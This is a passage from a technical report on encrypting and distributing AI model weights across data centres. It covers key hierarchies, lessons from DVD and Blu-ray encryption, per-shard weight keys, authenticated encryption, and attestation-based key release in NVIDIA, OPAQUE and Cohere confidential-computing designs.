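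Other parts of the draft are more useful against this thief. Accelerators keep their keys in a dedicated secure component that the host cannot read, and sensitive operations on the keys that protect a model require two authorised people. The rule on physical media does not describe how a drive's key should travel, but the military practice of shipping a loaded switch separately from its Z-key suggests that the key should take a different route from the drive.

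An owner could also encrypt each drive under a key used only for that journey. When the drive arrives, the receiving enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again under its own key and confirms that the new copy works. Both ends then zeroize the journey key. Someone who copied the drive in transit would have to steal the journey key before then to read the weights. A short-lived key reduces the risk here because the owner can destroy the only key to a copy outside their control.

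This would matter even more if several sites trained a model together. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange training updates on physical media every day. The owner would then also have to track drives and destroy journey keys every day.

### Films on disc

The film industry has long experience with encrypted files that never change. A disc contains the whole film in encrypted form, and the buyer's own player or computer has to decrypt it.

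DVDs used the Content Scrambling System (CSS), which also had layers of keys. Stevenson (1999) analysed it in *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, working from source code that somebody had posted anonymously. Each disc carries 409 copies of its disc key, each encrypted under a different player key. A player uses its own key to recover the disc key, which decrypts a title key, which decrypts the film. This lets any player play the disc, but it also means that a thief with the key from one player can decrypt every DVD, as Schneier (1999) pointed out in *DVD Encryption Broken*.

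CSS failed partly because its cipher was weak. Its keys were only 40 bits long, and Stevenson could recover a disc key in less than 18 seconds on a 450 MHz computer without knowing any player key. A modern cipher with a 256-bit weight key does not have this problem. But Schneier argued that CSS would have failed even with a strong cipher, because a program that plays a film on an ordinary computer has to put both the key and the decrypted film in memory, where another program can copy them. He accepted that secure hardware would prevent this, but thought tamperproof hardware was "largely a myth".

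Technology companies and film studios developed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs. It used a standard cipher with 128-bit keys and could revoke a single player. According to *Advanced Access Content System* (2012), the specification from the licensing body AACS LA, every disc carries a "media key block". A player combines this block with its own device keys to calculate the media key, which unlocks the film's title keys.

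The revocation method gives each player a place at the bottom of a tree of keys. The player can calculate every key in the tree except those on the path from its own place to the top. To revoke one player, the licensing body encrypts the media key under the key at that player's place, which every other player can calculate. Revoking a scattered group takes an average of 1.28 encryptions per revoked player, each 16 bytes long, so a block that revokes a thousand players needs only about 20 kilobytes of encrypted keys.

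But the block is stored on the disc, so a disc made before a leak still carries the old block, and the leaked keys still open it. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) warned that revocation would protect only future titles, and that pirates could distribute small title keys far more cheaply than decoded films. The company was comparing AACS with an additional protection scheme that it favoured, but events soon supported its criticism.

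By early 2007, hobbyists had extracted title keys, each of which opened one film, from software players. In February, a forum member using the name Arnezami extracted a "processing key", one of the intermediate keys that a player calculates. Princeton University's technology-policy centre, CITP, reported that this one key could apparently decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market, because of a quirk in how keys had been chosen for the discs made so far.

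The licensing body did not want to revoke the affected players at once, because honest customers would have been unable to play new discs. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) describes how the makers instead issued free updates with new keys. They also had to restructure their software so that attackers could not find the new keys the way they had found the old ones. This took months, and studios reportedly postponed some releases. The licence also entitled manufacturers to 90 days' notice before a revocation.

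The first discs that the leaked keys could not decrypt were due in shops on 22 May 2007. Five days earlier, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program to copy them. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had extracted a key from another player and kept it secret until the licensing body had revoked the others. The licensing body had to give another 90 days' notice before it could revoke the new key, so the discs on sale would remain unprotected for months.

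The value of such a contest depends on how quickly attackers find the next key. If they need three weeks and each revocation takes another 90 days, new discs are safe for about three weeks out of every sixteen. Once the next key leaks, people can also decrypt the discs sold during those three weeks. Independent Security Evaluators noted that piracy does most of its financial damage in the first few weeks after a film's release, so a studio may still benefit from a delay of a few weeks. An AI company that fears misuse of its model gains less from such a delay.

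Independent Security Evaluators also pointed out that an attack on one player often works on every player of the same model, so an attacker whose player stops working can buy another and repeat the attack. The licensing body can revoke players one at a time, to little effect, or revoke the whole model and penalise honest customers. If somebody found a way to extract keys from a widely used accelerator, the owner of the weights would face a similar choice, with far more expensive hardware.

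Model owners have some advantages over film studios. They send weights to a limited number of sites instead of selling millions of copies, so they have some hope of finding and deleting old ciphertext. They can also immediately refuse to issue a key, without waiting to press new discs, and a TEE offers protection that software players on ordinary PCs lacked. These advantages are smallest on a customer's premises, where the customer is in much the same position as the buyer of a disc.

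### What changing keys does achieve

Changing keys protects new versions of a model, much as a new media key block protected later discs. Suppose a thief has the file for version 1 and its weight key. That key will not open version 2 if the owner encrypts it under a new one. The owner also has to change any KEK the thief may have, or the thief can unwrap the new weight key when it is delivered. How much this protects depends on how much the versions differ. If version 2 is version 1 with a little extra training, the thief already has most of it, whereas a model trained from scratch has weights the thief has not seen.

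The owner can also shut out any device that has not yet received the weight key, such as a stolen server with the ciphertext on its disk, by never sending the key. Revocation is much weaker against a server that has already decrypted the model. A properly working server will zeroize its key and clear the weights from memory when told to, but an attacker who controls the server can copy both first.

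Finally, the owner can make it harder for a thief to obtain a matching key and file by encrypting each site's copy of the model under a different weight key. A key stolen in Ohio then cannot decrypt a file stolen in Frankfurt. The sites need different weight keys as well as different KEKs. If the owner encrypts the model once and wraps the same weight key for both sites, a thief who unwraps Ohio's copy of the key can open Frankfurt's file.

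Regular re-encryption likewise limits each key to files from one period. If the owner re-encrypts the model every month and reliably destroys the old ciphertext and the old weight key, a key stolen in January does not open a file stolen in June. A thief who has only the key or only the matching file then has at most a month to get the other.

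## Laying out the keys for a model sent to several sites

An owner has to give each site its own weight keys so that a theft at one site doesn't expose files at another. If each shard also has its own key, one model can need several hundred weight keys, all of which the owner has to generate, store and deliver. The layout here is an invented example that combines parts from military practice, NIST's standards and existing products, and its key lifetimes are illustrative.

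The owner sends the model, a one-terabyte file with one trillion parameters, to four sites, including Ohio and Frankfurt. Each site has 4,096 accelerators and runs 32 copies of the model. Each copy is split across 128 accelerators, each holding a shard of about 8 GB.

An owner could design the keys in six steps:

1. Count the sites, the accelerators and the shards.
2. Decide how much of the model a single stolen weight key may open. This sets the number of weight keys.
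3. Add KEKs to store and deliver the weight keys, with a separate KEK wherever the damage from a theft should stop.
4. Give each key one purpose and a lifetime.
5. Choose the ciphers, and label each wrapped key with the model, site and dates it is for.
6. Work out what a thief would get from each key and each piece of hardware. If the answer is too much, return to step 2.

### A weight key for each shard at each site

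The owner encrypts the whole model separately for each site, so a model with 128 shards sent to four sites needs 512 weight keys. Together the keys take up 16 kilobytes and protect four terabytes of ciphertext. Encrypting all four copies takes a little over half an hour at two gigabytes a second.

At each site, the 32 accelerators that run the same shard share a weight key. Separate keys would multiply the amount of ciphertext by 32 and hardly reduce the loss from a theft, since all 32 accelerators hold the same weights. They would mainly help to trace a leak, because if a shared key appears on a forum, the owner can tell which site and shard it came from but not which accelerator.

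Separate keys for each site don't stop a thief from combining shards after decrypting them. Someone who decrypts shards 1 to 64 in Ohio and shards 65 to 128 in Frankfurt has the whole model.

### Five layers of keys

The weight key for shard 41 in Frankfurt would travel as follows:

1. The owner's HSM generates a random 256-bit weight key. A server that already holds the plain weights encrypts the shard with it, because an HSM is too slow to encrypt a terabyte.
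2. The HSM wraps the weight key under the release KEK, which belongs to this version of the model, and the owner stores the result. A backup of the release KEK, wrapped under the root key, is stored separately.
3. For delivery, the HSM unwraps the weight key internally, wraps it under Frankfurt's site KEK and sends the packet to an HSM in Frankfurt.
4. An accelerator that is about to load shard 41 generates a fresh key pair and sends the public key with its attestation. The Frankfurt HSM checks the attestation and encrypts the weight key for that public key.
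5. The accelerator decrypts the weight key and then the shard.

The last column of the table assumes that the thief also has the wrapped keys and encrypted files that the stolen key can open.

| Key | Who generates it, and where it stays | What it may encrypt | Lifetime | Nearest COMSEC counterpart | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root key (1) | The owner, in an offline HSM | Backups of release KEKs | 2 years | A spare Z-key locked up away from the switch | Potentially every release |
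| Release KEK (1 per model version) | The owner's HSM | The 512 weight keys, in storage | Life of the release, up to 2 years | Z-key | The whole model |
| Site KEK (4) | The owner's HSM, with a copy in the site's HSM | Weight keys on their way to one site | 3 months | Transfer KEK | The whole model, and any other release sent under the same KEK |
| Device key (a key pair for each accelerator) | The accelerator, which never reveals the private key | One weight key, on its way from the site's HSM | One loading of a shard | U-key of a single telephone | One shard, or 0.8% of the model |
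| Weight key (512) | The owner's HSM; plain copies only in HSMs, the encrypting server and accelerators | One shard at one site | Until the owner re-encrypts or withdraws that copy | X-key | One shard, or 0.8% of the model |

The release KEK lets the root key stay offline. If the root key wrapped the weight keys directly, the owner would need it for every delivery. With a release KEK in between, the owner needs the root key only to back up a new release KEK or recover a lost one. The release KEK also makes a model easier to retire, though besides zeroizing it, the owner has to destroy the KEK's backup, the packets wrapped under site KEKs and any weight keys that remain at the sites.

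In the military pattern, a KEK outlasted the traffic keys it delivered, but here a weight key may outlast several site KEKs. Replacing the weight keys means re-encrypting a terabyte for each site, while changing a site KEK means rewrapping only 128 small packets.

The usual American reference for key lifetimes is NIST's Special Publication 800-57, whose latest final version is Revision 5, Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020). As a general guide, it allows a symmetric KEK to wrap new keys for up to two years, but only for about a day or a week if the KEK wraps a very large number of keys in a short time. The example's KEKs each wrap a few hundred keys at most, so the two-year limit applies. The three-month lifetime for a site KEK is stricter and matches the U.S. Army's limit for transfer KEKs in extensive networks.

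Barker and Barker (2025) have drafted Revision 6, and NIST took comments on it until 5 February 2026. The draft adds NIST's new quantum-resistant algorithms and a section on storing keys. It also discusses keys for storage separately from keys for establishing other keys between two parties, much as the example separates the release KEK from the site KEK. Encryption Consulting, a firm that advises companies on key management, still recommends Revision 5 and tells companies to give each key only one purpose.

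### What captured hardware yields

Suppose a thief has a site's encrypted files and can extract any key from hardware they capture. One accelerator gives them 1/128 of the model, or about 0.8%. A server with eight accelerators, each running a different shard, gives them 6.25%. A rack of 64 gives them half the model, and two racks can give them all of it. Four servers are enough for a quarter of the model, which RAND thought might confer dangerous capabilities if the model is a mixture of experts.

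The owner could reduce the loss from a stolen server by having its eight accelerators run the same shard for eight different copies of the model. The thief would then get only 0.8% of the weights. But the model would run more slowly, because the accelerators that run one copy constantly exchange results, and they would have to do so over the connections between servers, which are much slower than those inside a server.

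These figures hold only while each accelerator has the key to a single shard. A data centre's scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, may restart a copy of the model on different accelerators after a fault or a change in demand. An accelerator that ran shard 41 may then receive shard 97. If it keeps the old key, a thief who captures the accelerator gets two shards.

If the scheduler assigns shards at random and no device erases its old keys, a piece of hardware that runs a fraction *f* of the model at a time will, after *m* assignments, have accumulated on average

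1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*m*</sup>

of the model's keys at that site.

| Assignments | One accelerator | Server of eight | Rack of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 27.6% | 96.9% |
| 12 | 9.0% | 53.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 52 | 33.5% | 96.5% | Almost 100% |

With a new assignment every week, a single server would accumulate nearly all the keys within a year. The 128 separate keys would then give little more protection than one key for the whole model.

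The simplest remedy is to assign each accelerator a shard number for the life of the release and keep spare accelerators for faults, though this makes the scheduler less flexible. Alternatively, an accelerator could zeroize its old weight key before requesting another, but the owner then has to trust the accelerator's software to erase it. The site's HSM can enforce a limit without relying on that software. It records which keys it has released to each server and refuses any request that would take the server past, say, 16 shards. Even a server that never erased a key could then expose no more than 12.5% of the model.

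The accelerator should also use a new device key for each loading and erase the old one, which gives the deliveries forward secrecy.

All this assumes that each accelerator unwraps its own weight key in a secure component like the one in the draft SL5 standard. If a program in the host's TEE receives the keys for all eight accelerators instead, a thief who breaks into that TEE gets 6.25% of the model, so separate device keys add little protection.

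### Choosing between symmetric and public-key wrapping

The owner and the site's HSM can use AES Key Wrap, which NIST specifies in Special Publication 800-38F. The method uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a symmetric cipher. It adds an eight-byte check value to the weight key, so a 32-byte key becomes a 40-byte packet, and mixes the parts together in six passes. If somebody has altered the packet, or the HSM uses the wrong KEK, the check fails and the HSM outputs nothing.

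Both ends need the same KEK in advance. For four sites, couriers can carry a new KEK in tamper-resistant hardware every three months, as military couriers did. They cannot do that for 16,384 accelerators that need a fresh key each time they load the weights, so the last hop uses public-key encryption.

The example uses ML-KEM, a key-encapsulation mechanism that NIST standardised in 2024. NIST's *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* defines such a mechanism as a set of algorithms that lets two parties establish a shared secret key over a public channel. The Frankfurt HSM uses the accelerator's public key to produce a random secret and a ciphertext that contains it. It sends the ciphertext to the accelerator, which recovers the secret with its private key. The HSM then uses the secret as a KEK to encrypt the weight key with AES Key Wrap, and sends the wrapped key to the accelerator.

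With this division, anyone who records traffic between the owner and Frankfurt gets only keys encrypted with AES. To record an ML-KEM exchange, they would have to get inside the site's network. The disadvantage is that the Frankfurt HSM can use all 128 of the site's weight keys, which total four kilobytes and can decrypt the whole model.

The owner may not want to leave an HSM with that much access on a customer's premises. Instead, the owner's own HSM could encrypt each weight key directly for the accelerator that needs it. It would send the site 4,096 packets instead of 128, which is still very little data. But the site could not start a new copy of the model while its connection to the owner was down, and anyone recording that connection would capture the ML-KEM exchanges.

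### Encrypting each shard in chunks

The owner needs to protect the weights against alteration as well as theft. Many ciphers, including AES in counter mode, generate a stream of random-looking bits and combine it with the data. With these ciphers, an attacker without the key can still flip any bit of the decrypted weights by flipping the same bit of the ciphertext. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a tag, a short check value that nobody can compute without the key.

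AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption, combines counter mode with a 16-byte tag. It numbers the 16-byte blocks of a message with a 32-bit counter, so a message can contain only about 2<sup>32</sup> blocks, or 64 GiB (about 69 GB), before the counter repeats. A one-terabyte file must therefore be split into at least 15 messages.

An 8 GB shard fits in a single message, but smaller chunks are more practical. An accelerator must not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, and with a single message it would have to process all 8 GB first. With chunks of 16 MiB, each shard has 466 chunks, and an accelerator can check each one as it arrives. The tags add only about 7 kilobytes to the shard. The owner should also include the shard number, the chunk's position and the total number of chunks when calculating each tag. Otherwise, an attacker could swap or remove chunks, and every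 remaining tag would still be valid.

AES-GCM also requires a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. In this layout, each weight key encrypts one shard once, so the chunk's position can serve as the nonce. If the owner corrects a shard and encrypts it again under the old key, the nonces repeat and both versions use the same keystream. Someone with both encrypted files can then cancel out the keystream and see where the versions differ. If they already have one version unencrypted, they can calculate the other. So the owner needs a new weight key whenever a shard's contents change, even if nobody has stolen the old one.

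### Labels and release conditions

A wrapped weight key looks like any other random string, so each one needs a label, such as "release 7, Frankfurt, shard 41, expires 31 March". Without the label, an attacker inside the site might replace the current wrapped key and files with those from release 6, an older version with weaker safeguards, and an accelerator would decrypt them normally.

The cipher has to protect the label as well as the key. AES Key Wrap has no separate field for a label, but the owner can wrap the label and the key together. A 32-byte key with a 24-byte label becomes a 64-byte packet, and the receiver checks the label after unwrapping it. AES-GCM can instead leave the label readable and include it in the tag, so that any change to the label makes decryption fail, but the owner has to avoid repeating a nonce under the KEK.

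An expiry date works only on equipment that runs approved software and has a reliable clock. A thief who has the KEK can unwrap an expired packet and ignore the date.

OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest is a file that accompanies the model and sets much more detailed conditions. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026). The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software fingerprints and hardware evidence that a server must present. The model's builder and the custodian who operates the key-release service both sign it.

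When a server asks for the key, the custodian's service sends it a single-use challenge. The server returns an attestation that includes the challenge and a temporary public key. If the attestation matches the manifest, the service encrypts the model's key for that public key, so an attacker who relays another server's attestation cannot decrypt the model's key. The service must also know in advance which manifest to accept. Otherwise, a customer could write a permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it with the request.

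Siddique ran a demonstration with two requests, using synthetic attestations and loading no weights. The service released a placeholder key to software with an approved fingerprint and refused it to a modified version. The public test suite has 91 cases, which Pogorelec divides into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the suite as a self-test of the reference software, covering signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and models derived from the original.

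A manifest can establish that a server runs the approved program, but the program may still be unsafe. Siddique points out that a function that exports the weights still works after attestation if it is part of the approved program. The owner has to find such a function in review before signing.

In the four-site example, a manifest could supply the conditions that the Frankfurt HSM checks before it releases a weight key. The owner would still have to decide how to divide the model into shards and which KEKs to use. Siddique describes releasing a model key to a serving program, which in practice may run across a whole server or several, so the manifest alone does not provide the 0.8% limit for a single accelerator.

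### Recorded files and future attacks

An eavesdropper can keep encrypted weights and wrapped keys for years and wait for a better way to decrypt them, so the owner has to choose ciphers that will stay secure for as long as the model is worth stealing or could help somebody do harm.

The best-known concern is that a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, the most widely used public-key methods. If the owner delivered a weight key with either, someone with a recording of the delivery could recover the key later. AES is much less exposed. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, would reduce the search for a 256-bit key from 2<sup>256</sup> steps to about 2<sup>128</sup>, which is still far out of reach. The quantum threat is the main reason to choose AES-256 over AES-128, and to choose ML-KEM, which relies on a problem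 about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that has no known efficient quantum solution.

AI has become a second reason. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model had found attacks on a weakened version of AES and on HAWK, a digital signature scheme.

AES scrambles each block of data in rounds. AES-128 has 10 rounds, and the new attack works only on a seven-round version, where it is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It still requires the owner to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> blocks of the attacker's choosing under one key. A terabyte of weights contains about 2<sup>36</sup> blocks, and the attacker chooses none of them. AES-256 has 14 rounds, so the result gives no practical reason to avoid it.

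HAWK was a candidate for a quantum-resistant signature standard and had been through two years of expert review. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the new attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com (September 2026). HAWK and ML-KEM both use lattices but rely on different problems, and Anthropic says the attack does not affect lattice cryptography in general. An attacker who breaks a signature scheme such as HAWK can forge new signatures, including attestations if the hardware uses that scheme, but cannot decrypt old recordings the way they could with a similar flaw in ML-KEM.

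The cryptographer Matthew Green, writing on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), considers symmetric ciphers safer than public-key encryption. Their designers can make them as messy as they like, which leaves little structure for an attacker to exploit. Public-key encryption needs a neat mathematical problem with a hidden shortcut for the holder of the private key, and too few people have studied those problems, especially the newer lattice ones, to rule out better attacks. He also points out that the HAWK attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly than people had, which is work that suits AI.

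Less-studied ciphers look like a poor choice for encrypting weights. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five AI models each broke six to twelve full-strength schemes in the harder tier of CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released in July 2026. Anthropic warned that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve, and that nobody should assume AI's abilities will stop at this level.

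An owner can prepare for a flaw in ML-KEM by choosing its largest version, ML-KEM-1024, which NIST places in the same strength category as AES-256. If someone found an attack that halved its strength, as happened to HAWK, about 128 bits would remain. The same attack would leave the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, with about 64 bits, within reach of a well-funded attacker. ML-KEM-1024 ciphertexts are still small, at 1,568 bytes for one accelerator or about 6.4 megabytes for a whole site. The owner can also combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve key exchange, so that an attacker has to break both.

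Delivering the site KEK by courier gives the strongest protection against a flaw in a public-key scheme, because the owner never sends the KEK through one. The military practice of delivering upper keys by hand is slow, but it suits secrets that must stay safe even if the public-key schemes in use today are later broken.

### How a reviewer can check a layout

A reviewer can start with a diagram that has an arrow from each key to everything encrypted under it. The arrows from Frankfurt's site KEK lead to 128 weight keys, and from those to the 128 shards that make up the whole model. The reviewer follows the arrows from each key and compares what they reach with the maximum loss the owner has accepted.

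The reviewer should next check the keys by location, since thieves usually break into a machine or an account and take all the keys they find there. In the example, the biggest concerns are the Frankfurt HSM, the owner's online HSM, and the server that encrypts the shards, which holds the plain weights. The reviewer should also ask where the owner keeps the master copy, because the 512 weight keys protect only the copies at the four sites. Keeping the master copy in an ordinary storage account would make those keys pointless.

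Backups need particular attention because they can bring together keys and data that the design keeps apart. A nightly backup might contain both Frankfurt's encrypted shards and an exported copy of its site KEK. The only backup of the root key might also be encrypted under a release KEK whose only backup is encrypted under the root key. If a fire destroyed the original keys, the owner could open neither backup.

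A diagram shows only what the designers intended, so the reviewer should also try to break the rules on test equipment. They could send a Frankfurt accelerator a packet meant for Ohio, an expired packet, or a shard with two chunks swapped. They could also request a seventeenth shard key for one server. The equipment should reject and log every attempt. The reviewer can then erase the site KEK from a test site and ask the staff to get the model running again. If the staff can do so only with an unencrypted copy of the KEK that somebody saved on a laptop, the diagram is missing a key.

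## Enrolling accelerators and releasing the first key

In the four-site layout, the Frankfurt HSM releases a weight key to any accelerator that passes its checks, so the owner has to decide which accelerators should be able to pass. Armed forces decide in person which telephones receive keys. A cleared technician carries the first key in a fill device to a telephone that somebody in the unit has signed for, loads the key by hand and listens for a dial tone, and so knows from being there which telephone has the key.

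Loading keys by hand would work badly in a data centre. At five minutes each, Frankfurt's 4,096 accelerators would take about 340 hours, and staff would have to repeat the work whenever the accelerators reloaded the model. The technicians would also be carrying unencrypted weight keys, which they could copy as Walker did. The owner therefore needs a way to recognise an accelerator remotely.

### An identity set at the factory

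An accelerator's identity starts with a secret key that the manufacturer burns into the chip. NVIDIA says that software, firmware and the host never have access to this key in its Blackwell accelerators.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the identity works on the earlier H100. NVIDIA has published few details, so the researchers worked this out partly by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. When an H100 starts, it derives an attestation key from its burned-in secret and measurements (fingerprints) of its firmware, and it signs its reports with that key.

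A chain of five certificates links the attestation key to NVIDIA. They cover the attestation key, the individual chip, the authority that issues identities to chips, the chip model, and NVIDIA's root key. The program that checks the chain uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver cannot supply a false one.

The chain proves that NVIDIA made the chip, but not who owns it or where it is. An attacker could buy the same model of accelerator, install it at home with the owner's approved software, and obtain a valid attestation. The weight key would then go to the attacker's machine.

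The owner can close this gap with a register of approved chips. When accelerators arrive in Frankfurt, two staff members could request an attestation from each one, compare its identity certificate with the maker's delivery list, and record the certificate along with the server's location. They should do the same for the servers' processors, which have their own keys and certificates. The HSM would then refuse any chip missing from the register, even a genuine one.

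### How the weight key reaches the server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a protocol for delivering the key. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. The protocol involves a key service, which holds the KEK, and an enclave, which here means a program running in a TEE. It works as follows:

1. The host starts the enclave and passes it the encrypted weights and the wrapped weight key.
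2. The enclave generates a temporary key pair.
3. The hardware produces a signed attestation document that includes the temporary public key.
4. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key service, by way of the host, and sends the document and the wrapped weight key.
5. The key service checks the document. If it passes, the service unwraps the weight key with the KEK.
6. The service encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
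7. The enclave decrypts the weight key with its temporary private key, and then decrypts the weights.

The enclave sends the weight key *K* encrypted under the KEK, *E*<sub>KEK</sub>(*K*), and receives it back encrypted under the temporary public key *P*, *E*<sub>P</sub>(*K*). The host relays both messages but cannot decrypt either.

The signed document has to contain the public key, as OPAQUE's manifest does, so that nobody can forward a genuine document with a different key.

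The enclave program contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could find them by reverse-engineering it. The owner, operator and customers can therefore all inspect its code, and the same program can load many different models.

This arrangement lets the key service store a single KEK instead of every weight key. But whoever controls the server can choose which wrapped key to send, so the HSM also has to compare the label inside each packet with what that server should be running.

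### What the key service has to check

A valid signature shows only that the document came from a chip with a certified key. The service also has to compare the document's contents with what the owner has approved.

| Check | What the service compares | What could obtain a key without this check |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware identity | The certificate chain with the maker's root, and the chip with the owner's register | A software imitation, or a genuine chip in a stranger's hands |
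| Firmware | Measurements and version numbers with the maker's published values | A chip with altered or outdated firmware |
| Software | Measurements of the program, operating system and launch settings with the owner's approved values | A modified program that exports the weights |
| Operating mode | The chip's settings with the required ones: confidential mode on, debugging off | An approved program whose memory an administrator can read |
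| Freshness | The random number in the document with the one the service has just sent | A document saved from an earlier request |
| Revocation | Every certificate with the maker's current revocation data | A chip whose signing key is known to have leaked |

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* gives much the same grounds for refusal. According to Gu and colleagues, the report from an H100 contains 64 measurement records. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values for those versions, and compares them with the records. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

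A match shows that the firmware is a genuine NVIDIA release, but an old version with a known flaw could still match the list for that version. Unless NVIDIA has withdrawn that list, the owner also needs to set a minimum firmware version.

NVIDIA cannot supply expected values for the owner's program, so the owner has to calculate them. Reviewers read the source code, but the measurement covers the compiled program, which may contain code that reviewers never saw if an attacker has taken over the machine that built it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build as one remedy. Several parties compile the same source separately and should get identical files. If the owner and the Frankfurt operator get different files, they can find out why before anyone approves the program.

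The freshness check limits what an attacker can do after extracting a server's temporary private key through a software flaw. A saved document is useless without the matching private key. But if the service accepted old documents, an attacker with both could keep sending the same document after the owner repaired the server, and decrypt the weight keys that came back.

### Which chip decrypts the weights

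A server contains both general-purpose processors and accelerators, and the scheme's security depends on which of them receives the weight key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for accelerators that have a TEE.

In the **single-TEE** design, only the accelerator can decrypt the weights. The key service releases the weight key only in response to the accelerator's own attestation. Host programs pass along ciphertext they cannot read, so they don't need a TEE. The four-site layout assumes this design.

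In the **two-TEE** design, a program in a TEE on the host's processor receives the weight key and decrypts the weights. It then re-encrypts them under a key it shares with the accelerator, which decrypts them again, so the plain weights exist on both chips.

An accelerator without a TEE can work as an extension of the processor's TEE, but the weights then cross the connection between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not completely secure.

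The confidential mode of NVIDIA's H100 depends on the host's processor. Gu and colleagues explain that it works only with a **confidential virtual machine**, a complete operating system and its programs, running in memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the host. The virtual machine holds sensitive code and data before they go to the accelerator and has full privileges to configure the accelerator, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can also defeat the accelerator's protection. Intel's *GPU attestation* recommends checking the processor and the accelerator together, because the processor's TEE establishes trust in the accelerator.

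Encrypting the weight key for the H100 would not be enough to make this a single-TEE design, because the accelerator would also have to verify the programs it runs. The H100's report covers its firmware and configuration, but the virtual machine chooses those programs. A malicious program could decrypt the weights on the accelerator and copy them back out.

### NVIDIA's reference architecture

In June 2026, NVIDIA updated a reference architecture for running proprietary models in virtual machines on customers' own hardware. The architecture also has a version for containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. NVIDIA designed it for companies that sell frontier models to customers who want to keep their data in-house. The customer receives an encrypted model, and a key service releases the key only after attestation.

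NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* specifies that the model key goes into the confidential virtual machine on the host. The container version does the same, and runs each group of containers inside a small confidential virtual machine. Both versions therefore follow the two-TEE design.

The owner therefore has to trust the processor, its maker and its firmware, as well as the accelerator and its maker. The owner also has to trust the virtual machine's operating system, drivers and model-serving program. NVIDIA requires every component with access to unencrypted weights to be inside the attested boundary. But attestation cannot show that those components are free of flaws, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable code inside the virtual machine among the dangers the design does not cover.

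With separate shard keys, a thief who breaks into one server's virtual machine gets 6.25% of the example model. NVIDIA's description refers to a single model key. If one key encrypts the whole file, a thief who breaks into any one of the 16 virtual machines that run a copy could decrypt the entire model. The release protocol works equally well with separate keys, but the owner has to set them up.

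NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* builds the design from commercial products. One program from the security company Fortanix registers and attests workloads, and another manages and releases keys. NVIDIA presents this as one validated implementation and says other key managers could fill the same role.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a similar project with the open-source Tinfoil community. The model's provider releases the key after attestation, and the processor's TEE decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerator. Red Hat described the technology as under development, not a supported product.

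AI labs that run their own dedicated hosts can also use a mode NVIDIA describes, which keeps the infrastructure's owner outside the trusted boundary but leaves the lab's host software and administrators inside it. This may suit a lab that rents its building or machines, but it gives less protection against the lab's own staff.

### Cohere's encrypted vault

The AI company Cohere uses the same components in its Model Vault Encrypted service. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the model runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, connected to an NVIDIA accelerator in confidential mode. Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, verifies the evidence.

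In Cohere's system, the customer decides whether to trust the server. The customer's software checks the server's attestation before sending anything, and refuses to connect if the hardware is not genuine or the code is unexpected. It then encrypts each request with a key that the TEE generated and Cohere never receives, so Cohere's network and load balancer carry only ciphertext.

Cohere describes this as protection for customers' requests, and does not describe releasing a weight key. The service is still useful evidence for a weight-key scheme, because the customer's software, like the owner's key service, must check whether a distant server is safe to receive a secret. The main difference is that a customer who wrongly trusts a server exposes the requests they send to it, while an owner who releases a weight key to the wrong server may lose the model permanently.

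The attestation service, which Cohere calls independent, is separate from Cohere. But when the virtual machine runs on an Intel processor, Intel both makes the processor and checks the evidence it produces. An owner could avoid this by running their own verifier, though it would still rely on Intel's certificates.

### When the service releases a key to the wrong machine

A key service can follow the protocol exactly and still release a weight key to an unsafe machine if its reference values are wrong. In NVIDIA's container version, the software provider and the platform operator register these values, but the operator is also one of the parties that should never see the weights. If the operator could add a modified program's measurement without the owner's approval, the service would release the key to that program, with no forgery needed. The owner should therefore sign the list of approved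 values, as in OPAQUE's manifest.

Honest mistakes can have the same effect. An engineer might approve a debugging version for a test and forget to revoke the approval. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave can decrypt weights in debug mode, somebody can probably decrypt them outside the TEE. Values that are too strict can cause outages. If the operator updates the firmware before anyone registers the new measurements, every server that restarts will fail attestation, and staff may be tempted to switch off the check.

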